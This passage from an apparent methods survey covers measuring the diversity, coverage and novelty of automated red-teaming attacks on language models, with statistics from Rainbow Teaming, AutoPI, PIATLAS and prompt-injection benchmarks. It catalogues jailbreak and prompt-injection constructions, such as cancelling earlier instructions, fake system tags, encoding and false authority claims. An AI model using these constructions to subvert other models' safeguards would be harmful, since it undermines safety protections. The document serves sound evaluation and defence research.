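| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% of cells, QD-Score 64.2 | 74%, 80.2 | 96%, 102.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58%, 63.9 | 75%, 77.0 | 98%, 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68%, 81.2 | 80%, 101.3 | 98%, 130.2 |

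On Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of an unsafe reply per filled cell is about 0.7 for both GFlowNets and the new method, so the new method's QD-Score was higher because it filled more cells. The new method still scored higher on that target when Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, although its score fell to 96.2 and that of GFlowNets fell to 71.7.

The new method's lead is not very surprising, since only that method trained on the labels that define the score. The results also somewhat weaken the objection to embeddings, because GFlowNets filled 12 to 17 percentage points more of the cells than REINFORCE without training on the labels. Encouraging variety among embeddings may well have produced some variety of style and topic, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two methods differ in other ways.

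The grid still mixes topic variety with variety in attack style. An attacker who applies role play to all 14 risk categories fills 14 cells, while one who uses all 11 styles on a single category fills only 11. A tester interested in how attacks are constructed should compute the index over styles alone, or within each risk category.

The strongest objection to Wang and colleagues is that a label score, like coverage, misses whatever its taxonomy leaves out. Their style judge must choose one of 11 labels, with no option for an unlisted style or a combination. It could therefore label ten new constructions as role play, which would make their label diversity zero. Embedding distance might separate them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles could change the cells and the absolute scores, and they leave a systematic test to future work. Their relabelling experiment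 doesn't test this, because it changed the judge but kept the same list.

Another way to measure diversity is to let the attacker name its own strategies and count them. This needs no fixed taxonomy, but somebody still has to decide when two strategies are different. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, reports the total number of strategies found. Li, Li and Shao, discussing the later attacker TreeTeaming, argue that a count ignores how the strategies are related, and that many entries in an unstructured library are superficial variations on the same approach. TreeTeaming uses a language model to invent strategies and arrange them in a tree.

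They instead embed each strategy's name and prompt, and compute a distance score and an entropy score from its nearest neighbours. In one experiment they capped both the tree and an unstructured library at 15 strategies, so counting strategies could have shown little difference between them. Against GPT-4o, the entropy score was 2.705 for the tree and 2.538 for the library.

One limit of the neighbour scores is that they are sensitive to the number of strategies. Li, Li and Shao compared the strategies TreeTeaming found against GPT-4o with a collection drawn from 15 published methods. The published strategies had the higher distance score when five were taken from each source (0.215 against 0.205), but TreeTeaming's scored higher when 15 were taken (0.275 against 0.263).

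They acknowledge another limit, that the scores use only text even though the attacks combine text and images. They know of no established way to measure diversity across both. They add a plot of combined text and image embeddings, in which the strategies form separate clusters. A plot helps spot overlapping strategies, but it doesn't give a number that another team can compare with its own.

Neither labels nor distances are enough on their own to measure diversity. If a set has a high mean distance but nearly all its tests share one label, the attacker may have reworded a single attack or found constructions that the taxonomy doesn't distinguish. Reading a sample of the tests should show which. If the labels vary but the masked texts are close together, the tester should check the labels first.

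### What a diversity figure must state

A diversity figure should come with enough detail for someone else to recompute it:

- What the tester masked, including how they handled the harmful request, names and shared templates, or whether they compared only attacks on the same request.
- The encoder and its version, with any instruction it received. A word score needs the sequence length N instead, and a label score needs the taxonomy and the value of m.
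- The summary, given as a formula. Names are unreliable here: Su and colleagues found "Remote-Clique" used for the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and for their mean in another, and the sum grows with the number of pairs.
- The number of tests, and whether they are all attempts or only successes.

A complete statement of measured diversity might read "mean pairwise cosine distance of 0.42 over 200 successful attacks, with each harmful request replaced by the same placeholder", followed by the name and version of the encoder. Anyone ranking two attackers by this figure also needs sets of equal size and should check that the ranking holds under a second encoder.

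## Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, a tester must choose a reference space of categories and label each test with the ones it covers. Coverage scores differ mostly because testers choose different reference spaces.

### What the categories describe

The categories can describe the harm an attacker wants to cause, how the attack is built, the channel through which it reaches the model, or a combination of these.

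| The categories describe | Examples | What a full score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Fraud, self-harm, weapons | Whether the attacks used more than one construction |
| Construction | Role play, encoding, false claims of authority | Whether the same constructions work for other harms or channels |
| Delivery channel | Web page, email, tool output, stored memory | Whether other constructions would work through the same channel |
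| A grid of two or more | Fraud requested through role play | Anything the axes don't describe |

Whether to measure coverage of harm categories, constructions or channels depends on how the tester will use the score. A company that has to show it tested every topic in its usage policy needs to measure coverage of harm categories. Constructions matter more if the attacks will be used to train the next model. An engineer deciding which inputs to filter needs to measure coverage of channels.

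Testers can use a grid to answer several of these questions together, but the number of cells grows quickly. Ten harms, 34 techniques and five channels make 1,700 cells, so 1,000 tests that each hit one cell could fill at most 59% of them. Some cells may also be impossible to fill. For example, an agent that can't browse has no web-page channel, so its tester should drop those cells and say so.

Several later grids follow the archive that Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues built in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). It crosses ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, and each of its 100 cells holds one prompt. At each step, the program picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell. A language model rewrites the prompt, first to fit that cell's risk category and then to fit its attack style. If the new wording is too close to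 the original, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the one drawn by the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer.

After 2,000 steps, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archive's prompts successful against two Llama models. Because the archive holds one prompt per cell, this success rate would also be its coverage over successes if every prompt matched its cell. Samvelyan and colleagues only partly check this. They choose the cell before writing the prompt, partly because a classifier might assign a finished prompt to the wrong cell. GPT-4 judged only whether the answer was unsafe in any way. A second evaluator, Llama Guard, counted a prompt as successful only if the answer violated the cell's risk category. Neither evaluator checked the style, so a prompt filed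 under misspellings could contain none.

Whoever builds the grid also chooses its size. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses the same procedure with ten risks and twelve styles, which gives 120 cells. A full archive of 100 prompts from the original grid could fill at most 83% of them.

### PIATLAS, a list of constructions

To derive the six classes of PIATLAS, Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed and consider which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. Each of the six parts they identify defines a class:

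- Instruction manipulation changes the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions.
- Structural spoofing changes where the text appears to come from, for example with a fake system tag.
- Obfuscation changes how readable the text is, for example by encoding or translating it.
- Social engineering changes the reason to comply, for example with a false claim of authority.
- Scenario framing changes the situation, for example by presenting the request as fiction.
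- Output coercion changes the form of the reply, for example by forbidding a refusal.

Boundary rules determine how to classify the common hard cases. For example, a claim of authority counts as structural spoofing if it is made through a fake system tag, but as social engineering if it is made in ordinary prose.

The main evidence that six classes are enough is that Damianakis and Psounis mapped 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes to them and never needed a seventh. They did the mapping themselves, and they describe the six classes as a heuristic approximation that new attacks could overturn. The techniques and sub-techniques will change sooner than the classes. The published list has 131 sub-techniques, and AutoPI uses 132 because one technique had no sub-techniques and needed an entry. Anyone reporting a coverage score should therefore state which version of the taxonomy they used.

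### Grain and overlap

Coverage depends on the grain of the reference space, which is its level of detail. In one AutoPI run against Qwen3.6-35B, the successful attacks covered all of the classes, 31 of the 34 techniques (91%) and 78 of the 132 sub-techniques (59%).

Coverage of fine-grained categories is informative only when there are many successful attacks. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the same version of AutoPI succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios. It covered five of the six classes but only 10 of the 132 sub-techniques. Six successes were almost certain to cover a low percentage of the sub-techniques, so that percentage mostly reflects how rarely the attacker succeeded.

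Broad categories give too much credit for a single successful attack. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted 2,521 attacks from the research literature into a taxonomy with 507 categories at its lowest level. Sixty of these are catch-alls that each contain at least ten distinct attacks. The largest, for adversarial changes to images, contains 126, and success with any one of them would cover the category.

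A sensible compromise is to split a category when its members need different defences, and to stop splitting when labellers can no longer agree. Reporting coverage at two levels of detail takes little extra work and shows how much the result depends on the choice of level.

Overlapping labels cause a different problem. PIATLAS labels apply to stretches of text, so one attack can carry several, and the median template in the curated corpus has two classes and three techniques. If an attack that combines five techniques succeeds, all five count as covered, even if only one of them made the target comply. To find out which techniques caused the success, the tester would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the attack.

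Every success covers at least one class, because an injection that only states the attacker's request still counts as instruction manipulation. One attacker's four successes against Claude Haiku 5.5 were all of this kind, so its class coverage was 1/6. A tester should therefore report the average number of labels per success. That average was 2.1 sub-techniques for AutoPI's sweep, the phase in which it tries each sub-technique in turn, and five to six for the attackers it was compared with.

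### Attempted, realised and successful cells

A cell is attempted if the tester tried to write a test for it, realised if a test's text has the property the cell describes, and successful if a test with that property made the target fail. The numbers of attempted, realised and successful cells can differ a good deal.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 132 successes from AutoPI's sweep (coincidentally also the number of sub-techniques). Only 97 (73%) were labelled with the sub-technique the attacker model had been told to use. The labels matched the broader technique in 78% of successes and the class in 85%. Attempted coverage can therefore overstate realised coverage.

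Some of the missing 27% may be due to labelling errors, because a single labelling call missed about 13% of the sub-technique labels in a reference set. The 73% also covers only successful attacks, and the attacker model may have followed its instructions either more closely or less closely in the failed ones.

To explain an empty cell, the tester also has to label some failures. In the run where 78 sub-techniques succeeded, another 54 never did. The target may have resisted them, the attempts may have been poor, or some may have come too late in the order, since AutoPI stops at the first success in each scenario. Labelling all of the run's roughly 305,000 attempts would be a lot of work, but a random sample of failures from each empty cell would show whether the attacker model ever produced a proper example.

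### How AutoPI labels a text

AutoPI's labelling procedure is a good example for other testers because the labels don't depend on what the attacker intended. Claude Opus 5.5 labels each successful text in three separate calls. Each call includes only the text and the taxonomy's definitions, not the attacker's name, the scenario or the requested sub-technique. In each call, the model lists every sub-technique present and quotes the words that show it. A label counts if at least two of the three calls give it.

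Votes are counted separately at each level. If all three calls return the same technique but different sub-techniques, the technique counts and no sub-technique does. All three calls had to agree for Claude Haiku 5.5, because there were few successes and one wrong label could noticeably change the score.

Damianakis and Psounis measure agreement by dividing the number of labels two calls share by the number that at least one of them gave. If one call gives two labels and another gives the same two plus a third, their agreement is 2/3. Average agreement fell as the categories got finer, from 0.96 for classes to 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques.

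This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since three calls to the same model can make the same mistake. The accuracy check on AutoPI's labels could have missed a mistake common to all the pilot calls, because the 120 labels that one author judged were ones on which those calls had disagreed. The PIATLAS paper has a better check on a similar procedure. Its first author labelled 300 texts without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets matched with an F1 score, which combines missed and spurious labels, of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques.

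Another drawback of labelling attacks with a commercial model is that the provider's safety filter can block some of the calls. Damianakis and Psounis had 5.2% of their calls blocked, and they excluded the 119 texts left with fewer than two sets of labels. The exclusions were uneven across attackers, reaching 10% of one attacker's broken scenarios. If a filter blocks some constructions more often than others, the test set may appear to lack those constructions, so the tester should report the exclusions by attacker.

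### An audit of cells

Iyer and colleagues used their taxonomy to measure how much of the field's attack space public benchmarks test. They built a grid of four targets by six techniques. The targets are bypassing safety training, hijacking tools, extracting information and disrupting the service. Each technique gets around a particular defence, such as input filtering or the separation of trusted from untrusted text. They then read the documentation of three benchmarks and placed the attacks in the grid.

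| Benchmark | Size | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18 attack methods, 510 harmful behaviours | Four, all for bypassing safety training |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases | Two: injection through outside content, to hijack tools or extract information |
| AgentDojo | 629 cases | The same two as InjecAgent |

Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover 6 of 24 cells (25%), or 4 without HarmBench's two partly covered cells. Three more benchmarks covered no additional cells. Iyer and colleagues' grid puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, although the paper states that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the others.

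The 25% figure depends heavily on the denominator. About 80% of the 507 categories fall in cells that the benchmarks cover, because researchers have concentrated on the same attacks as benchmark designers. Iyer and colleagues reject this higher figure because it treats research attention as a measure of threat. Their objection is fair, but the 25% figure includes cells that tests made only of prompts mostly can't cover, since one of the six techniques manipulates the model's internals. Excluding that technique raises coverage to 6 of 20 cells, or 30%.

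They also argue that splitting rows or columns could only lower the percentage, but an uneven split can raise it. If they split the safety-training row into two kinds of harm and HarmBench's four techniques covered both, the score would rise from 25% to 33% (10 of 30 cells). The empty row is a more reliable finding than the 25%, because none of the benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt the service, however the techniques are grouped. Such attacks exist, including one that made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as much text.

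In the same audit, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the cell for extracting information through injected content, but none of the 507 categories falls in that cell. Different labelling rules are a likelier explanation than the one Iyer and colleagues give, a gap in their collection of papers. They placed agent benchmarks by mechanism and goal, but assigned attack categories to techniques using the taxonomy's structure or individual review. A coverage score is hard to interpret unless the same rules apply to the tests and the categories.

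### Pairs of categories

A test set can cover every category separately and still miss most combinations of categories. Pairwise coverage is the share of all category pairs that appear in at least one test.

Suppose each test has nine yes-or-no properties, which makes 18 categories. A test with all nine properties and a test with none of them cover all 18. There are 36 ways to choose two properties and four combinations of answers for each choice, so there are 144 pairs of categories. Each test covers a different 36 of them, so the two cover 72, or half. They cover only two of the 512 possible combinations of all nine answers.

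*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injections by nine such properties. These include whether the user can see the injected text, whether the attack is split over several inputs, whether it waits for a condition, and whether it changes what the agent remembers. Some properties depend on the user's task and the surrounding system. For example, an instruction to falsify an invoice total is on-topic if the user asked about that invoice and off-topic otherwise.

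One study labelled nine prompt-injection benchmarks and pooled the results. The benchmarks covered the individual categories broadly, but 19 of the 144 pairs of categories (13%) were missing. Of the 36 pairs that join two of the rarer categories, 15 (42%) were missing, compared with 4 of the other 108. A typical test uses a visible, plainly worded instruction that arrives in a single input and takes effect at once. The rarer properties appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them, and someone building a benchmark on attacks that wait for a condition has little reason to hide the text as well.

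The true gap may be smaller than 13%. Chang and colleagues labelled the 208,095 distinct attacks in one benchmark, LLMail-Inject, through its four scenarios, so individual attacks could have properties that the labels don't capture. Chang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether AgentDojo's injected text comes from a source the agent trusts, so AgentDojo couldn't fill any pair involving trust.

The audit labels three properties by what the attacker intended: whether the injection changes the agent's memory, its actions and the outcome of the user's task. If the labels depended on actual results, an attack designed to let the user's task finish would change category whenever a weak agent failed to finish it. Labeling by intent is a reasonable way to describe a benchmark, but it doesn't show which combinations of properties make attacks succeed.

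A small experiment suggests that some untested regions contain failures. Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo cases and had a model rewrite each one to be conditional, on-topic and aimed only at changing content. GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 originals but failed on 7 of the rewritten cases (17.5%). With four added defences, the failure rate ranged from 2.5% to 20%.

The three properties may not fully explain the increase. The model that rewrote the cases could alter the user's task as well as the attack, and it may have written better attacks. A control group of rewrites that kept the original properties would have helped separate the effect of the properties from the effect of rewriting.

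### What lies outside the list

Labelling rules can hide failures that are missing from the reference space. PIATLAS labels a text as instruction manipulation if it passes no other class's test, so an uncatalogued construction could be mistaken for a plain command.

Damianakis and Psounis set four conditions for adding a class. The construction must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, must not fit as a technique of an existing class, must appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and must need its own kind of defence. Requiring three sources keeps the list stable, but a tester who is the first to find a new kind of failure cannot add a class for it, so a novelty score should record the finding instead.

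Iyer and colleagues took a more speculative approach by including attacks that no paper in their collection mentioned. They found these attacks, which make up 106 of their 507 categories, in other security literature or worked them out from a threat model. This puts possible failures in the denominator before anyone has tested them. But some of these attacks might never work, which would keep coverage below 100% however thorough the tester was.

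Whichever approach a tester takes, an "other" label is useful mainly if someone reads the texts given that label. The tester should also publish how many such texts there were.

### Estimating how many families are unseen

Statistics can help estimate how many families an attacker hasn't found yet. Ecologists have the same problem when they sample insects and want to know how many species they missed. The number of species seen only once helps them estimate this, because each of those species could easily have been missed too.

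Suppose an attacker's 100 successes come from 12 families. Four families appear once, two appear twice, and the other six appear many times. Let n be the number of successes, s the number of families seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice.

Good-Turing: chance that the next success is from an unseen family ≈ f₁ / n = 4/100 = 4%

Chao1: total number of families ≥ s + f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + 16/4 = 16, approximately

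*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, explains that the estimate is a lower bound on the total number of kinds, so dividing the number of kinds seen by it gives an upper bound on the share seen. In the example, the attacker has found at most about 75% of the families (12 of 16).

Statisticians also use "coverage" for a different quantity. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) defines Good-Turing sample coverage as 1 − f₁/n, which is 96% in the example. This is the estimated chance that the next success comes from a family already seen. It can be high even when many rare families are still missing.

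A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, helps a tester decide whether to continue. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as estimating how many new kinds will appear in a given number of further draws. For 50 more successes, half as many as the tester already has, it gives about 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 new families. Families seen many times contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

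These numbers are rough. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that the Good-Turing estimate has extremely high variance. Chao1 is also unreliable when the counts are small, because a single labelling error could change it substantially. If one of the four families seen once had appeared twice, the estimate would be 13.5 instead of 16. If one of the two seen twice had appeared only once, it would be 24.5.

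If one attack can belong to several families, f₁/n instead estimates the average number of new families the next successful attack will add. The chance that it adds at least one is equal to or lower than that number.

### Why the estimate describes one attacker

Marcel Böhme brought these methods to software testing in *STADS* (2018). He compares a program that generates test inputs to an ecologist taking samples, and each kind of behaviour the inputs trigger to a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will trigger a new kind of behaviour.

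The estimate applies only to the process that produced the sample. If a red-team attacker never writes in French, its successes don't show whether French attacks would work. AutoPI's main run had no successes with three techniques (fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal) that worked for at least one other attacker on the same target. The estimate also can't detect a family that the labeller doesn't recognise, because the labeller would count its members under another name.

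The formulas also assume that each success is an independent draw from a fixed process. Most strong attackers adapt to earlier results, which breaks this assumption and can make the estimates too high or too low. An attacker rewarded only for success keeps returning to what worked, so few families appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate then approaches zero, even if many other families would succeed.

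An attacker built for variety can instead make coverage look too low. Suppose a Rainbow Teaming archive has one successful prompt in each of its 100 cells, and the tester treats cells as families. Every family then appears exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next success will be from a new family, f₁/n, is 100/100, even though no cells are left. Chao1 can't be computed with the formula above because f₂ is zero.

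A tester can get closer to the assumption by freezing the attacker after its search, turning off its memory of earlier attempts, and drawing a fresh sample of attacks on randomly chosen scenarios. The estimate then describes that frozen attacker on those scenarios against that target. It helps the tester decide whether more runs of the same attacker are worth the money, but it isn't evidence that a different attacker would find nothing new.

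### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether coverage predicts how well a software test set detects faults. They generated 31,000 test sets for five large Java programs, planted small artificial faults in the programs, and counted how many each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was low to moderate.

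Test set size matters in the same way for red-teaming, so anyone who claims that a set finds more failures because it has higher coverage should compare it with sets of the same size.

Red-team coverage is most like code coverage when it counts attempts, because an attack can use a technique without making the target fail, just as a software test can execute a line of code without revealing a fault in it. When red-teamers count only successes, every covered category contains at least one failure by definition. The question is then whether broad coverage predicts anything beyond the set, such as how well training on the attacks would help a model resist others. Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI partly to generate attacks for such training, but they have not yet trained a model on them.

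Inozemtseva and Holmes planted the faults themselves, so they could count the ones a test set missed. A comparable red-teaming experiment would need a model trained to have particular weaknesses and testers who look for them without being told what they are.

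## Measuring novelty against a corpus of known failures

A failure that fits no category can still count as new, but "new" has no meaning until the tester names a reference corpus. Researchers who claim novelty use very different corpora.

| Reference | Question it answers | When a known attack still looks new |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own history | Is the attacker still changing what it writes? | The attacker hasn't tried it yet in this run |
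| Seed prompts or instructions | Has the attacker moved away from its starting material? | The starting material doesn't contain it |
| Public benchmarks and collections | Does this failure appear in the published collections? | It circulated somewhere else |
| Everything the tester's organisation knows | Does this failure tell the organisation anything? | Only outsiders know about it |

Supporting a claim that a failure is unknown to the field requires comparing it with at least the public collections, and preferably the organisation's own records too. The published measures described next use the first two references, which are available from any run.

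### The attacker's own history

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and rewards it for novelty as well as for eliciting toxic replies. One novelty reward falls as a test shares more word sequences with the attacker's earlier tests, and the other falls as the test's embedding gets closer to theirs. Repeating a test should therefore earn a smaller reward each time, which pushes the attacker to try different tests.

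*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the embedding reward stops working as the history grows. The reward averages a test's distance from everything the attacker has written, so each earlier test counts for less as more are added. Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 tests and then finds an outlier at a distance of 1 from all of them. An exact copy of the outlier would have a mean distance of 1,000/1,001, or 0.999, from the history. Even with 1,000 copies in the history, the next copy would still get 0.5.

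Zhao and colleagues show that when a test nearly repeats the one before it, the reward changes by at most 2/(t + 1), where t is the number of earlier tests. An attacker that has found one outlier can therefore keep producing near-copies of it and still receive almost the full reward. In their plots, the curiosity-driven attacker's tests mostly drift in a single direction.

They fix this by averaging over only the 16 nearest earlier tests. In the example above, the reward then reaches zero once the history holds 16 copies. They also stop rewarding the attacker for drawing out ever more harmful replies and require only that the average harm score pass a threshold, because they consider a score of 0.96 hardly better than one of 0.83. This leaves the attacker freer to vary its tests.

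They tested the first change separately by restoring the full history. Attack success rates by test were close to 69% in both versions. The full-history version had a higher mean cosine distance (0.411 against 0.391), the quantity its reward was built from, but less varied wording (0.792 against 0.834 on 1 − Self-BLEU). These gaps fit the explanation, but they are small for an experiment with three training runs per version.

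An attacker with a better reward for exploring may still produce attacks that other people already know. When Zhao and colleagues changed the safety classifier, their attacker produced cybersecurity attacks. They call this a new category, but it is new only in the sense that the other attackers in the experiment hadn't produced any such attacks. They also compare their tests with an outside collection of prompts, but they treat more overlap as better because it suggests that the tests read like real ones.

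### Seeds and instructions

Some attackers start from seed prompts and rewrite them. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, introduced two scores for how far such rewriting goes, and their 2026 paper on personas uses them again. For the seed score, they subtract the embedding of the seed from the embedding of each successful prompt, which gives a vector for the change:

a = embedding of the successful prompt − embedding of its seed

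Seed score = mean of |aᵢ − aⱼ| over all pairs of successful prompts

The second score has the same form, but subtracts the closest unsuccessful prompt instead of the seed.

In the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues describe these scores as distances to the seed and to the nearest prompt, and conclude that personas of ordinary users produce the most novel prompts. However, the formulas measure how much the changes differ from one another. If every prompt moves one unit from its seed in the same direction, the seed score is zero. If half of them instead move one unit in the opposite direction, the score is about 1, although every prompt is still one unit from its seed.

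A high seed score does imply that the prompts moved some distance from their seeds. Two change vectors can't be further apart than their combined length, so the mean distance from the seeds is at least half the score. Averaged over six target models, the score was 1.762 with generated user personas and 1.697 without them, so the mean distances were at least 0.88 and 0.85. These lower bounds are too close to show which prompts moved further.

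Even a true distance to the seed would measure only how much the attacker had changed its starting material. The seeds here were harmful requests from HarmBench, and wrapping one in a well-known jailbreak would produce a prompt far from the seed.

Measuring overlap with the attacker's instructions has the same problem. In *VERA-V*, Liao, Lochab and Zhang (2026) train an attacker model to write pairs of prompts, which their program turns into images meant to make a target model produce harmful content. They infer that the attacker generates "novel adversarial strategies" because the BLEU overlap between these prompts and the attacker's system prompt is 0.0001. The score is good evidence that the attacker isn't repeating its instructions, but a jailbreak copied word for word from a public forum would also score close to zero unless the instructions quoted it.

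### Building a corpus

To compare tests with what other people already know, a tester has to build a corpus, and public collections are the obvious place to start. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses them instead of generated prompts to make results comparable with earlier work and to reduce the risk that researchers build in their own assumptions about what attacks look like. Its sources include AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the Deepset prompt-injection dataset. The twelve jailbreak families that *Beyond AUROC* (2026) takes from a single release are another source. They include adversarial suffixes, translation into Zulu, persuasion and prompts collected from real users.

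These collections also contain prompts that are not known failures. Datasets made for testing attack detectors include harmless prompts, some full of suspicious words, and other datasets include harmful requests stated plainly, with no attack technique. The tester should remove the harmless prompts and mark the plain requests, then record which model each remaining attack broke and who or what judged it a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that one automated judge can reject a reply that another counts as a success, so "known failure" may mean different things in different parts of a merged corpus.

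#### Duplicates

Public collections often copy from one another. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses one dataset for training and another for its test jailbreaks, but the creators of the first dataset took its jailbreak prompts from the second. A corpus that includes both would contain many prompts twice.

Exact duplicates in the corpus don't change the distance from a test to its closest known failure. But they distort the threshold when the tester sets it using part of the corpus, because a prompt with a copy elsewhere in the corpus has a distance of zero. This makes known attacks look easier to recognise than they are. The tester should therefore remove exact duplicates and keep near-duplicates on the same side of any split.

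#### Topics

If the corpus contains an attack construction with only one request, the same construction with a different request may look new. For example, the adversarial-suffix prompts in the release used by *Beyond AUROC* shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. *Beyond AUROC* rebuilt the set using the same construction with 850 different requests.

The simplest remedy is to mask the request in both the tests and the corpus. A tester who can't cut the request out cleanly can subtract its embedding from that of the full prompt. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) illustrates that the resulting vectors group attacks by method. Deng and colleagues use the same subtraction for seeds, but their score averages over pairs of tests. Measuring the distance from each test's vector to the closest vector in a corpus instead would turn it into a novelty score.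 The method needs the bare request for every corpus entry, though, and prompts collected from real users often lack one.

#### Families

Each entry also needs a family label, because setting the threshold requires leaving out whole families. The family names in a public release aren't always suitable labels. Three of the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC* are versions of the same persuasion attack written by different models, so they should share one label. Two others both use an attacker model to refine prompts, and a careful labeller might merge those too.

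#### Cutoff date and private reports

The tester should freeze the corpus on a stated date, before looking at any scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to search harder for earlier examples of dull attacks than of exciting ones. The date should be as close as possible to the run, since an attack published between the two would wrongly look new. This risk is greater when the attacker is a language model, which may have learned published attacks that an older corpus lacks.

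Private reports, such as bug reports from outside researchers, usually can't go into a corpus that others will see. An organisation can keep them in a separate corpus, with each report dated by when it was received. It can then publish one novelty result against the public corpus, which others can recompute, and another against both corpora combined. If another organisation holds the reports, it can run the comparison itself and return only the distances. These can still reveal private information, because a tester who sees a distance close to zero can infer that somebody has already reported that attack.

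### Why gaps make attacks look newer

Adding known failures to a corpus can lower a novelty score but never raise it, so a score measured against an incomplete corpus is an upper limit on the true score. The tester can't tell from the corpus how far below that limit the true score is, because that depends on the missing failures.

Public attack datasets have known gaps. *Gate AI* (2026) groups public datasets by attack family and counts about three times as many direct prompt injections as indirect ones (38.5% of samples against 12.6%). It reports little coverage of low-resource languages and no coverage of attacks that plant an instruction in memory for a later session. An attacker that wrote ordinary memory attacks would therefore score high on novelty against a corpus made from the same datasets. A tester who gets a high novelty score should first check whether the tests fall in an area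 that the corpus barely covers.

The opposite error can occur if the corpus contains entries that aren't failures. A new attack could look familiar because the closest entry is a harmless prompt full of suspicious words.

### Setting a threshold

A mean distance is enough for comparing two test sets, but a tester who wants to find the new attacks in a set needs a threshold. The program flags a test as possibly new if its distance to the closest known failure is above the threshold. The tester can choose the threshold, and estimate how well it works, by pretending that each known family in turn is new:

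1. Remove one family from the corpus completely.
2. Split each of the other families in two. One half stays in the corpus, and the other half stands in for known attacks that an attacker has rediscovered.
3. Measure the distance from each stand-in to its closest entry in the corpus, and choose the threshold that only 5% of stand-ins exceed.
4. Count the share of the removed family that exceeds the threshold.

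After repeating this for every family, the average of the shares in step 4 estimates how often the threshold would catch an attack from a new family. The removed family must not influence the threshold, because a new family would be unknown when the threshold is set.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, using eleven attack methods and holding out one at a time. They represent each prompt by the target model's internal activations and measure how unusual it would be for each known method. For each method, they average this measure over the last ten prompts, and they keep the lowest average. Three values in a row above a threshold raise an alarm. They set the threshold using only known methods, so that alarms occur in at most 1% of streams from one known method and at most 5% of streams that switch between two.

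This detector caught 46% of the streams that switched to an unseen method. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream caught 65%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 test streams from a single known method. These figures are for streams with 500 prompts from the new method, and a tester who has to judge each prompt separately has much less evidence. The estimates are also rough because eleven methods is a small sample of possible attacks. The 95% interval for the 46% figure is 34% to 63%.

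Most of the methods that Qian and colleagues missed were close to a known one. The correlation between a method's distance from its nearest known method and its detection rate was 0.98. This makes the family labels important. If a tester removes one version of the persuasion attack but leaves the other two in the corpus, few of the removed prompts will exceed the threshold, and the novelty measure will look worse at catching new families than it is.

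Failing to separate a family from its dataset has the opposite effect. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes research in which many of the features that attack detectors relied on were shortcuts specific to one dataset. If all the examples of a family come from one dataset, that dataset's formatting alone may put the removed prompts above the threshold. It is safer to estimate the catch rate from families that appear in at least two datasets.

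#### A similar test with a different meaning

Researchers also leave out one attack family at a time when testing whether a detector can tell attacks from harmless prompts, and detectors often score very well. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) recognised 99.98% of attacks from unseen families. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, scored 92% to 100% on five jailbreak patterns.

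These figures don't show that a program can recognise an attack as new. A detector can catch an unseen family because that family resembles known ones, but the same resemblance makes it hard to flag as new. The lowest figure in the second study, 92%, was for appeals to ethics, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the pattern least like the others. A novelty threshold would probably work best on that pattern.

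### What a flag is worth

Suppose a threshold wrongly flags 5% of known attacks as new and correctly flags 80% of attacks from new families. The tester applies it to 1,000 successful attacks, 10 of which come from new families.

Known attacks flagged: 5% of 990 = 49.5

New attacks flagged: 80% of 10 = 8

Share of flagged attacks that are new: 8 / 57.5 = 14%

The program flags about 58 attacks as new, but only 8 of them are. Most flags are wrong, even though the threshold is fairly good, because known attacks are much more common than new ones. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

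| New among 1,000 successes | Known attacks wrongly flagged | New attacks caught | Attacks flagged | Share of flagged attacks that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 80% | 58 | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% | 15 | 34% |
| 100 | 5% | 80% | 125 | 64% |
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 50 | 0% |

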